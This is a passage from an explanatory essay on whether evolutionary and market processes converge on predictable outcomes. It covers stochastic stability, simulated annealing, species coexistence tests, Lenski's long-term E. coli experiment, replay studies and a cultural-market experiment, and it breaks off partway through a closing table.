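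Bergin and Lipman prove that this is possible for almost any model of how mistakes affect a process with finitely many states. Well-chosen error rates, however small, can bring the process as close as desired to any long-run distribution it could have without mistakes. They can therefore select any strict equilibrium, meaning one where any player who switched alone would do worse. In their view, a modeller who uses mistakes to predict a single outcome has to explain why the error rates are what they are.

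The theorem's result depends on error rates falling towards zero at different speeds. If players at A always made mistakes one ten-thousandth as often as players at B, all B would remain stochastically stable. When ε is 1%, both this rule and the cubic rule give one mistake in a million at A. An observer of one population could not tell the two rules apart, although they imply opposite results as ε approaches zero. For a forecast, it is better to estimate the actual error rates and calculate the waits from them.

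Local interaction also partly answers this objection. Weidenholzer reports an argument by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi about options that can spread from a small cluster. On the ring, a few adjacent mistakes are always enough to leave all A, but leaving all B takes at least one mistake for every two players. A large enough ring is therefore harder to move away from B than from A, even if mistakes at A have the cubed rate.

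Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong raise another objection, about options that nobody would choose deliberately. Suppose that 100 players can also light fires, which always leaves the person who lights one worse off than either kind of hunting would. If fires hurt rabbit catchers much more than deer hunters, a single fire could make deer the better choice for everyone. One mistake would then be enough to leave all B (rabbits), while leaving all A (deer) would still take many, so deer hunting would become stochastically stable. A prediction based on counting mistakes therefore depends on listing every mistake people might make, including very foolish ones.

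### Simulated annealing and the price of certainty

Simulated annealing, a search method that Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983, deliberately takes some steps in the wrong direction. A computer looking for the lowest point of a curve proposes small random steps. It accepts every downhill step, and accepts a step that goes uphill by an amount Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*). The temperature *T* plays the role of the error rate. The computer lowers it gradually, so the search moves freely at first and later settles.

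On the two-valley curve from the discussion of gradient descent, a search in the worse valley has to climb about 0.72 to cross the ridge. Its chance of crossing around step *k* is roughly proportional to e^(−0.72/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If *T* is *c*/ln *k*, this equals *k*^(−0.72/*c*). Over all steps, these chances add up to infinity if *c* is at least 0.72, so the search almost surely gets another opportunity to escape. If *c* is smaller, the sum is finite, and the search may stay in the worse valley forever.

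Bruce Hajek proved the general version in 1988 for searches over finitely many points. If the temperature at step *k* is *c*/ln *k*, the probability of being at a lowest point tends to one if and only if *c* is at least the largest climb needed to escape from any valley that does not contain a lowest point. The guarantee depends on extremely slow cooling, because halving the temperature squares the number of steps needed to reach it. With *c* at 0.72, the temperature reaches 0.1 after about 1,300 steps, 0.05 after 1.8 million and 0.025 after 3 × 10^12.

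Checking every point between −2 and 2 at intervals of 0.001 would take only 4,001 steps. In practice, people usually cool much faster, for example by 1% at every step, which loses the guarantee but often gives a good enough answer. On this curve, even a search held at a temperature of 0.1 would spend more than 99% of its time in the better valley in the long run.

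## Look for forces that keep variety under the filter

In the takeover example, types A and B each make up half of the population after 694 rounds. A settled population of hawks and doves looks the same, but its mixture will last, while the mixture of A and B is about to disappear. So anyone who cites surviving variety as evidence against an inevitable takeover has to show that something maintains it.

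Variety can last a long time even if no force maintains it. If two equally fit types start at equal shares in a Moran process with a million members, drift takes about 690,000 generations on average to remove one of them.

### The growth-when-rare test

Ecologists tell the two situations apart by testing each type in turn. They let the population settle without it, add a few members of that type, and measure whether their numbers grow. If each of two types grows when rare, neither will die out in a large population, because any decline reverses before the type is gone. In the takeover example, a rare A gains 1% per round on B, but a rare B loses about 1% on A, so the mixture fails the test. Hawks and doves pass because each gains almost 1% per round on the other when rare.

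*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* writes out the test for two competing species. Let *r*ⱼ be the rate at which species *j* grows in an empty habitat, and let *α*ⱼᵢ be the amount by which each member of species *i* lowers that rate. Species *i* on its own stops growing when it has *r*ᵢ/*α*ᵢᵢ members. A few members of *j* then grow at the rate

*r*ⱼ − *α*ⱼᵢ*r*ᵢ/*α*ᵢᵢ.

Suppose two plant species have growth rates of 1 and 0.8 in an empty field, and each individual lowers its own species' rate by 0.01 and the other's by 0.005. Alone, the first species reaches 100 plants and the second 80. When rare, the second grows at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the first at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so both persist, settling at 80 and 40 plants. If each plant instead lowered the other species' rate by 0.009, the second would shrink at a rate of 0.1 when rare, and the first would replace it. In general, to coexist, species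 must differ enough in what limits them to outweigh the difference in their competitive ability, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025).

The test is laborious with many species. In *Characterizing a stable five-species microbial community*, researchers introduced each of five bacteria into every combination of the other four, at a hundredth of the residents' density, and measured growth over a week. That took 75 tests, with six replicates of each.

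With more than two types, growth when rare no longer guarantees that all of them persist. Hofbauer and Schreiber worked out when it does for a broad class of models in *Permanence via invasion graphs* (2022). They list every group of species that can live without the others, and draw an arrow from one group to another if invasions could turn the first into the second. If the arrows never form a loop, all the species persist exactly when every incomplete group can be invaded by at least one missing species.

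Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a loop. Paper can invade a population of rocks, scissors can invade paper, and rocks can invade scissors, so no type can keep both of the others out. But the types still spiral towards extinction if losing lowers a type's growth rate more than winning raises it, so the size of the growth rates matters as well as their sign.

A type can also fail the test and still persist. Some species need a minimum number of members to reproduce, so they may live alongside others when common but die out when rare. Clark and colleagues add that growth rates measured when a species is rare vary widely with conditions, so an introduction may fail only because of the conditions in that trial.

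### Competitive exclusion and its limit

According to the competitive exclusion principle, the best-known argument against lasting variety, species competing for the same limited resource cannot coexist permanently. Suppose microbe A needs 2 milligrams of sugar per litre to maintain its numbers, and microbe B needs 3. A grows until it has reduced the sugar to 2 milligrams, and at that level B starves. If B is there first, it leaves 3 milligrams, which is enough for A to grow, so A displaces B whatever their starting numbers.

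The ecologist Simon Levin generalised the principle in 1970. He showed that in a large class of models, the number of species that stably coexist at constant population sizes can't exceed the number of factors that limit their growth. A population stays constant only if its growth rate is zero. With three species and two nutrients, this gives three equations in two unknown nutrient levels, which can all hold only by coincidence.

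Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, derives an economic counterpart for software agents that decide how many copies of themselves to run. If *m* constraints are binding, such as limits on computing power and memory, at most *m* types of agent typically survive.

Many natural habitats contain more species than nutrients, as Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*. This is consistent with Levin's result, because a limiting factor can also be a predator, a place or a time of year. One species may also produce a nutrient that another eats. If populations fluctuate, the amount of variation in a single nutrient can act as an additional factor. Levin warned that identifying the factors in practice would be "extremely difficult", so the limit is hard to use as a forecast. It is also only an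 upper bound, since a habitat with ten limiting factors may still end up with one species.

### Trade-offs and the long-term *E. coli* experiment

In a trade-off, a type can improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. If both abilities are useful in the habitat, two specialists may coexist, though a single type that was best at everything would replace them.

The clearest example comes from an *E. coli* experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988. NCBI, a US biology database, describes the set-up. Lenski founded 12 populations from the same ancestral strain and kept them at 37°C in a liquid with a small amount of glucose, their main food. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows about 100-fold, or 6.6 generations, before the food runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations to compare later bacteria with their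 ancestors. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that most of the populations have reached that number.

After about 6,000 generations, one population in the experiment split into two lineages that have lived together ever since, even though a well-mixed flask with the same conditions every day seems ideal for a takeover. The researchers called the lineages L and S because they form large and small colonies on a plate. L grows about 20% faster on glucose but releases acetate, which S starts eating sooner than L does once the glucose is gone. The more common L is, the more acetate there is for S, so each type does better when it is rare.

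Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explain why no single strain has done both jobs. Above a certain growth rate, a bacterium must release more acetate to grow faster on glucose. Faster growth also delays its switch to eating acetate afterwards. The minimum delay is proportional to 1/(*λ*\* − *λ*), where *λ* is the growth rate and *λ*\* is the rate at which switching becomes impossible, so halving the gap between them doubles the minimum delay.

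The researchers tested the explanation by mixing L and S in ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. All three mixtures approached the same stable ratio within several days. When the researchers added a large amount of acetate every day, S no longer depended on L to produce it, and L disappeared. L also disappeared when they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate. These results are strong evidence that the exchange of acetate maintains the mixture.

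The pair also seems to be a repeatable outcome. Mukherjee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations that started with three random strains and introduced a new random strain whenever one died out. All converged on the same two growth rates. The researchers assumed that no strain can escape the trade-offs, so the simulations do not test this. But Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which S evolved a new L-like type after researchers removed L. The new type lost to the original L when the researchers put them together.

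Sequencing suggests that such pairs are common in this experiment. Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* that 9 of the 12 populations held two lineages for tens of thousands of generations, both of which kept adapting. Slow selection is an unlikely explanation. If a lineage fell from 90% to 10% of a population over 20,000 generations, with no force maintaining both lineages, its average disadvantage would be only 0.02% per generation. The two would have had to stay almost exactly equal in fitness while each acquired new beneficial mutations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* also concludes that ordinary competition between lineages does not easily explain the pattern. However, researchers have studied the mechanism closely only in L and S.

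Other experiments give reason not to treat coexistence as the normal result. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how general it is. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no lasting lineages in several kinds of bacteria after up to about 3,000 generations, but that may have been too short a time, since new lineages in Lenski's experiment took about 16,000 generations on average to appear. In mice, according to *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut*, newly introduced *E. coli* split into types that lasted more than 6,000 generations when no *E. coli* already lived in the gut, but went through one takeover after another when a resident strain was present.

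### Genes that help one trait and harm another

A trade-off can also preserve variety within a species when a gene variant improves one trait but harms another. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. It can preserve variety even in a constant environment if individuals carry two copies of each gene.

Suppose that allele E helps flies lay eggs early but makes them less likely to survive, while allele L does the opposite:

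| Fly's two copies | Chance of surviving to breed | Eggs if it survives | Average eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| EL | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| LL | 100% | 80 | 80 |

When either allele is rare, almost all its copies are in EL flies, which lay 81 eggs on average, compared with 80 for the common type. The rare allele therefore increases in frequency by about 1.25% per generation, so selection keeps both alleles.

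That balance is fragile. If EL flies laid 85 eggs and LL flies 70, the averages would be 80 for EE, 76.5 for EL and 70 for LL, and E would take over. But the mixture would be much harder to upset if one copy of each allele gave a fly most of both benefits. With a 95% chance of survival and 92.5 eggs, EL flies would average about 88 eggs, more than either of the others. By allowing such differences in how the two copies combine, recent theoretical work found that antagonistic pleiotropy can preserve variety under a wider range of conditions than biologists long believed. They had thought the opposing effects must be strong and roughly equal.

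In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) looked for preserved variety in fruit flies after hundreds of generations of intense selection. They had ten fast populations that reproduced every 10 days and ten slow ones that reproduced every 28 days, all descended from flies caught in the wild in 1975. The oldest fast populations had been under selection for about 1,200 generations and had lost much of their genetic variation. The researchers started a new population from each of the twenty and switched it to the other schedule.

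Both sets of new populations soon came to resemble the established populations on their new schedule. After about 51 generations of slow breeding, the formerly fast flies' death rates at each age were statistically indistinguishable from those of established slow flies. After 65 generations, their genetic variation had rebounded, and the researchers found no significant difference from the slow populations at any of the 1.39 million DNA sites compared.

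Ordinary sequencing had missed some of the variation. At 38,227 of the sites that responded to the reversal, it had found only one variant in all ten of the original fast populations. By generation 65, the missing variant was detectable in at least six of the ten reversed populations at every one of these sites, and in all ten populations at 72% of the sites. Its average share was 25%. If a variant rose from 1% to 25% in 65 generations, its odds grew by about 5.5% per generation, which is far too fast and consistent to be drift.

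The researchers also sequenced one fast population about eight times as thoroughly as usual. Of 214,247 responding sites that had seemed to have a single variant there, 24,004 had a second one even after the researchers filtered out likely sequencing errors. However, most of the response to the reversal came from variation that was already visible.

The experiment shows that selection had removed much less variety than it appeared to. It is weaker evidence that selection was preserving the rare variants. Arnold and colleagues argue that drift would have removed them, because each fast population had an effective size of only about 900. They also argue that new mutations could not have produced the same response in so many populations. But the reversal showed that these variants become more common when rare under slow breeding. To show that selection maintained them under fast breeding, an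 experiment would have to find the same increase on that schedule. Neighbouring DNA sites are also inherited together, so the 38,227 sites are not independent pieces of evidence. The researchers call antagonistic pleiotropy a working hypothesis, since it may only have slowed the loss of variants.

### Local interaction

Where individuals meet only their neighbours, a type that would disappear from a mixed population may survive in patches. Bacteria often live this way. Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial structure* that nearby cells quickly absorb many of the substances a bacterium releases, so most interactions reach only a few cell lengths.

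They cite an experiment by the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues in which three strains of *E. coli* compete as in rock-paper-scissors. One strain makes colicin, a poison that kills a second, sensitive strain. A third strain is resistant and outgrows the poisoner, because making colicin slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance interferes with nutrient uptake.

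The researchers grew the three strains together in three environments, with three replicates of each, and moved them to fresh food every day for a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks, the poison reached sensitive cells everywhere. The sensitive strain fell below detectable levels, then the resistant strain outcompeted the poisoner and was the only one left. The researchers copied the pattern of colonies on each solid plate by pressing it onto velvet, then pressing a fresh plate onto the same velvet. All three strains survived on these plates, and patches of one strain advanced into patches of another.

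To check that the solid surface was not responsible, the researchers also pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. Only the resistant strain survived on those plates, as in the flasks. Local interaction was therefore necessary for the three strains to coexist in this experiment. The week was too short to show that they would coexist indefinitely, and the researchers stopped because new resistant mutants were appearing. In their simulations, three such strains could persist far longer, but not if the disadvantage of being resistant was too large or too small.

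Local interaction doesn't always preserve variety. On the ring of deer hunters, it let rabbit catching replace deer hunting within about 150 rounds. It preserved variety among the bacteria because every patch that gained ground was vulnerable to another strain.

### Fluctuating conditions

Conditions that alternately favour A and B do not preserve variety by themselves, because nothing helps a type recover when it becomes rare. Both types persist only if good periods help a rare type more than bad periods hurt it.

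This can happen through what ecologists call the storage effect. Suppose two kinds of shrub, A and B, fill a hillside. Half of all shrubs die each year, and seedlings fill the gaps in proportion to the seeds each kind produced. An A shrub produces four times as many seeds as a B shrub in warm years, and a quarter as many in cold years. When A is rare, a warm year multiplies its numbers by 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, and a cold year by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. One year of each multiplies them by 1.56. The same is true of B when it is rare, so both persist.

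A rare A can recover because surviving adults carry the gains from good years through bad ones. If every shrub died each year, a warm and a cold year would together multiply a rare A by 4 × 0.25 = 1, so it would not recover. The storage effect can also protect an inferior type. If B produced 20% more seeds than before in every year, a rare A would still grow by 31% over the two years if half the adults survived, but it would shrink by 31% if none did.

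Daily transfers may play a similar part in Lenski's experiment, since each day has a glucose season followed by an acetate season. In *Beware batch culture* (2017), Rocabert, Knibbe and colleagues simulated bacteria with evolving genomes under two feeding schedules. Two types could coexist long term when the bacteria were regularly transferred. Such pairs also arose under a constant supply of food, but a fitter mutant eventually took over. Real bacteria in constant culture have formed pairs that seemed stable, although most of those experiments lasted only a few hundred generations.

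### Evolutionary branching

Selection can also create the variety that it then preserves. In evolutionary branching, a population of one type evolves to a particular trait value, then splits into two types. Adaptive dynamics, the theory that describes this, applies the growth-when-rare test to mutants that differ slightly from the rest of the population.

Consider birds whose beaks suit seeds of a certain size. Let *x* be the beak size of the whole population, measured from the size that suits the most plentiful seeds, and let *y* be the beak size of a rare mutant. Two things affect the mutant. It does better if its seeds are plentiful, and it does better if its beak differs from everyone else's, because birds with similar beaks compete for the same seeds. In an invented example, its growth rate is

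1 − e^(*y*²/8 − *x*²/8 − (*y* − *x*)²/2).

| Beak size of the population | Beak size of the mutant | Mutant's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +2.8% |
| 1 | 1.1 | −2.1% |
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.4% |
| 0 | −0.1 | +0.4% |

At a beak size of 1, only mutants closer to zero spread, so the population moves step by step towards the most plentiful seeds. Once it arrives, mutants on both sides can spread, because they escape some of the competition. The population then splits into birds with smaller and larger beaks. Someone who watched only the approach would have predicted that every bird would end up with a beak size of zero.

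Whether the population splits depends on how far competition extends across beak sizes. If it extended three times as far, the number of mutants on either side of zero would fall by about 0.07%, and the population would not split. The theory also assumes that mutations are small and rare and that offspring resemble a single parent. In sexual species, interbreeding between the two groups can keep producing birds with intermediate beaks.

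The *E. coli* results fit this pattern. In Mukherjee and colleagues' model, slow-growing strains release no acetate, so two types cannot coexist. Selection for faster growth then raises growth rates into the range where they can. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* describes separate populations that each evolved a pair of types with different metabolisms. Similar types sometimes had mutations in different genes, so the split was more repeatable than its genetic basis.

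### Why unproductive firms survive

Firms in the same industry also differ widely in productivity, which is puzzling if competition removes the inefficient ones. In the narrowly defined US manufacturing industries covered by Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of the research, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. In 2016, economists at the OECD reported that the most productive firms had pulled further ahead of the rest since 2001.

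One explanation is that selection works slowly. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but if the more productive half of an industry grew 2% a year faster than the rest, it would take 111 years to go from 50% of output to 90%. New firms also keep entering, many of them unproductive, much as mutation keeps supplying less fit types.

Another is that the gaps are partly measurement errors. Economists often measure output by revenue, so a firm that can charge high prices looks efficient. They may also miss differences in the quality of workers or machines. But prices can't explain everything, because Syverson and two colleagues found gaps at least as large when they compared physical quantities of simple products such as concrete.

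Weak firms may also survive in protected niches. Wet concrete is expensive to transport, so an inefficient plant can keep nearby customers if its rivals are far away. Syverson found that concrete plants differed less in productivity where demand was denser and customers could switch suppliers more easily. This suggests that distance protects some weaker plants, but it doesn't show how much of the productivity gap in other industries has the same cause.

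Economists could distinguish slow selection from protection by following the same firms over time. If selection is merely slow, the weak firms' combined market share should keep falling. If a niche protects them, their share should level off, and it should recover after a temporary shock reduces it.

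## Rerun the process, or find natural reruns

One run of a process shows that an outcome can happen, but not how often it would. The most direct way to find out is to run the process again. What the reruns measure depends on where they start.

If several runs start from identical states in identical environments, any differences between their results come from chance. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, call this a parallel replay. In a historical difference experiment, researchers put populations that have already diverged into the same environment. If the descendants of different founders stay different, their histories still affect the outcome. The change that all the runs share, wherever they started, shows what the common environment selects. Researchers should also check a second environment, because a change that appears in both may come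 from a mutation that arises often.

### What matching runs can prove

Suppose 12 identical populations all evolve the same trait. If each run had a 22% chance of a different result, all 12 would match with probability 0.78^12, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, 12 matching runs are therefore consistent with up to a 22% chance that the next run will differ. For *n* matching runs, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

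| Runs, all with the same result | Chance of a different result that they still allow |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes the runs are independent, and it covers only the conditions and length of time tested. After 30,000 generations of Lenski's *E. coli* experiment, all 12 populations were still unable to live on citrate, a substance in their broth, but one of them gained the ability a few thousand generations later.

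### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined replaying the "tape" of life from the seas of the Burgess Shale, a set of Canadian fossils just over 500 million years old. He wrote that if every replay closely resembled real history, then "what really happened pretty much had to occur" (quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*).

Gould expected the replays to differ. He believed that the early seas held many more kinds of animal body than exist today, and that most of them soon died out. In his view, a biologist alive then could not have predicted the survivors from their anatomy or their numbers, so survival was close to random. The survivors' body plans then limited everything that evolved from them. Different survivors would have produced a different animal kingdom, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again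 in a million replays.

Gould accepted that physical laws constrain the general forms of organisms, in a passage Powell and Mariscal (2015) quote in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. But he thought these laws leave a very wide range of forms possible, and that history determines almost all the details biologists care about. Palaeontologists have since reclassified many of the strange fossils as early relatives of modern groups. Powell and Mariscal argue that this doesn't settle the matter, because if early animals were less varied than Gould thought, there were also fewer designs for the best ones to outcompete.

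Conway Morris argues from convergent evolution, which he finds at every level from molecules to behaviour. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved forms for burrowing, living in trees and living in fast streams. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia, but they closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Some Triassic reptiles evolved bodies so like those of dinosaurs that palaeontologists at first misclassified their fossils.

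One objection is that a few lucky steps, such as the first nervous system, may have made all the later repetition possible. Conway Morris replies that the parts for such steps usually existed beforehand. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Plants make acetylcholine, which animals use to send those signals. He concludes that a nervous system was likely to evolve. His case is weaker for steps that seem to have happened only once. He accepts that current evidence points to a single origin for mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in complex cells, and can only suggest that biologists may have overlooked another origin.

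### Which repetitions count as independent

Related species may evolve the same trait only because they inherited similar ways of building a body. Several groups of crustaceans, for instance, have turned front walking legs into feeding limbs by using the same inherited developmental pathways. If those pathways were an accident of early history, the repetition is consistent with Gould's view. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition".

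They propose judging each case by its specificity, independence and scope. A repeated trait is strong evidence against Gould if it is precisely defined, if it evolved through separate developmental mechanisms, and if the conditions for it would be common in other histories of life. The number of repetitions matters much less. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but it could not evolve in a replay without ants. A streamlined body would probably evolve in any fast swimmer, but Gould would have agreed with such a general prediction.

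Eyes are among their strongest cases. Camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses light on a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, in molluscs and even in some single-celled organisms. Light is also available almost everywhere. The gene *Pax-6* complicates the case because it starts eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and arthropods. Powell and Mariscal reply that the gene doesn't determine the features that make these eyes alike. They leave open whether light-sensitive cells, which may have originated only once, would evolve again.

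The anole lizards of the Caribbean are weaker evidence than they seem. According to American Scientist, each of the largest islands has similar types, including long-legged lizards that run on the ground and short-legged ones that live on twigs. In 1998, Jonathan Losos and colleagues showed that a lizard's closest relatives are usually the other types on its own island, so the same set must have evolved repeatedly. But all these lizards started with nearly the same body and development, so they support only the narrow claim that anoles on a large Caribbean island will evolve these types, not a claim about life in general.

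A lack of repetition can mislead too. Ten lineages of small live-bearing fish have independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which kills most animals even in tiny amounts. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, compared all 45 pairs of lineages and counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both members of a pair. They expected close relatives to share more of these shifts, as Blount and colleagues report from other studies, but they did not find this pattern. Lineages from springs with similar water and climate shared more. Some differences that look like accidents of history may therefore come from unmeasured differences in the environment.

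### Dividing change among adaptation, chance and history

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by keeping the environment the same. In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano and colleagues measured these three factors separately. They took one clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. All 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

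An invented example with two founders shows how the division works:

| Trait | Founder X at the start | X's three populations at the end | Founder Y at the start | Y's three populations at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.7 | 1.38, 1.40, 1.42 | 1.1 | 1.40, 1.42, 1.44 |
| Cell size | 1.0 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1, 2.4, 2.7 |

Adaptation is the change in the overall average, which for fitness is a rise from 0.9 to 1.41. Chance is the spread among populations with the same founder. History is the gap between the two founders' averages, after allowing for the gap that chance alone would produce. The fitness gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02, which is small enough for chance to explain, but the cell size gap shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.9.

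The real populations behaved in much the same way. They ended with similar fitness on maltose even though their founders differed widely. Cell size, which affected fitness less, still depended heavily on the founder and on chance.

### Citrate and the frozen samples

The broth in Lenski's experiment contains citrate to help the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask was much cloudier than the other 11 because its bacteria had begun to eat citrate.

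One success in 12 is weak evidence about the underlying odds. If all 12 populations had the same chance of evolving the trait in that time, the result would be compatible with any chance from about 0.2% to 38%. The result also doesn't explain why this population evolved the trait and the others didn't. This population may have happened to get a very rare mutation, or earlier mutations may have made the final step easier.

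Zachary Blount tested this by reviving the experiment's frozen samples and restarting the population many times from clones of different ages, none of which could use citrate. If a single rare mutation was enough, clones of every age should have been equally likely to evolve the ability, but if earlier mutations mattered, the successes should have come from later clones.

He reports in American Scientist that in almost three years he tested more than 40 trillion cells and saw the trait evolve again 17 times, always from clones of generation 20,000 or later. If a clone's generation made no difference, and only a quarter of the cells had come from earlier clones, the chance that all 17 successes would come from later ones would be below 1%. Something that happened in this population before generation 20,000 therefore seems to have raised the odds. Even then, the trait evolved extremely rarely,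 with fewer than one success for every 2 trillion cells tested.

Conway Morris accepts that the result depended on chance mutations but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and in nature *E. coli* sometimes acquires the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. His reply is fair if the question is whether some bacterium will eat citrate in some habitat, but it doesn't help someone predict whether a particular population will do so within 30,000 generations.

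In a more recent experiment, *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the starting point. They deleted a gene that *E. coli* needs to make fimbriae, the tiny hairs it uses to form a film on the surface of a liquid. They kept six populations with the gene and six without it in still culture tubes, where there is more oxygen at the surface, and did the same in well-mixed flasks. Making fimbriae takes energy, so the bacteria without the gene began with an advantage in both environments.

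After 215 generations, the populations without the gene had gained only about 4% in fitness in the tubes, compared with 29% to 40% in the other three groups. None had evolved another way to form a film. In the tubes, populations that still had the gene had overtaken the ancestor without it. In the flasks, where a film is little use, populations with and without the gene made similar gains. The same historical difference therefore mattered much more in the tubes than in the flasks. Patton and colleagues call the deletion a "dead end", but 215 generations is too few to show that populations could never overcome it.

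### Similar traits through different genes

Fission yeast and budding yeast share about 4,500 genes and can live in the same broth, which makes them useful for comparing histories. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) started 15 populations from one strain of fission yeast and kept them for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment with budding yeast. Contamination and pipetting errors destroyed five populations, and the other ten all became fitter than their ancestor.

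Within the species, evolution often repeated itself. In 19 genes, mutations took over in at least two of the ten populations, more than chance would produce. Five populations had such mutations in *pyk1*, a gene involved in breaking down sugar. Seven of the ten also became more sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, probably as a side effect of adapting to the low oxygen in their covered, unshaken wells.

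In budding yeast, mostly other genes had changed, especially those for mating and for making adenine, a component of DNA. This was partly because the chosen strain started with a defective adenine gene that made a toxic substance build up, so further mutations that stopped the build-up were beneficial. The fission yeast had no such defect. It also gained less fitness than the budding yeast, although it started out less fit and less fit populations usually improve faster. So history affected both which genes changed and how much fitness improved.

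Evolution can even look more repeatable in one environment when judged by traits and in another when judged by genes, as a study of seed beetles shows. In *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles*, Rêgo, Baur and colleagues (2025) used beetles from California, Brazil and Yemen that had lived at 29°C in the laboratory for more than 200 generations. They moved two lines from each region to 23°C and two to 35°C. For each line, they represented the changes in seven traits, including weight and number of offspring, as an arrow, and then measured the angles between the arrows. The angle is 0° if two lines changed in exactly the same way and 90° if their changes were unrelated.

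The average angle was 39° in the heat and 67° in the cold, so the traits evolved more repeatably in the heat. The genes evolved more repeatably in the cold, where all six lines shared 296 genes that showed signs of selection, compared with 51 shared by the six hot lines. Chance would produce two or fewer shared genes in either case.

This matters for forecasting adaptation from DNA. Among lines from the same region, those that were genetically further from the line best adapted to heat also tended to differ more from it in their traits (correlation 0.88). Across regions, the correlation was only 0.22. Rêgo and colleagues suspect that heat strengthens the interactions between genes, so the same mutation has different effects in beetles from different regions, but their data can't test this directly. The exact figures are also uncertain because there were only two lines per region at each temperature.

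### A music market in parallel worlds

Economic history offers few reruns, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts created some online for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, so its downloads measured how appealing each song was without social influence. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

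Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, as in a parallel replay. In one experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In another, participants in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the list put popular songs first. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. An observer could therefore predict that a few songs would get far more downloads than the rest, but not which ones.

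The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. Most songs then moved towards their false rank, so undeserved popularity became real. But the very best songs recovered over time, and the overall ranking did not stay reversed.

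In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that the runs were too short. He reanalysed the data and found that the better songs were still catching up when the trials ended. He then ran a longer experiment that again gave inferior options a false head start, and the better option eventually became more popular in every trial.

He explains this by noting that an inferior option can keep its lead only if people go on choosing it at least as often as others did before them. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but 95% of the first 100 people happen to choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to A's past share, the next person chooses A with probability 55%, so the share starts to fall. On average, A loses its majority after about 420 more choices. Its share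 takes roughly 25,000 choices to fall to 20%, because each new choice counts for less as the total grows. If an experiment stopped after a few hundred choices, a lead that came from early luck would look permanent.

van de Rijt limits his conclusion to cases where popularity affects people's opinions but not the value of the product or the chance of finding it. That excludes Arthur's competing technologies, which gain value from each new user. A shop that stocks only bestsellers may also keep an inferior product in the lead.

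### What repeats most and least

Lenski's 12 populations cover almost the full range from universal to unique outcomes:

| Outcome | Populations, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness | 12 |
| Larger cells | 12 |
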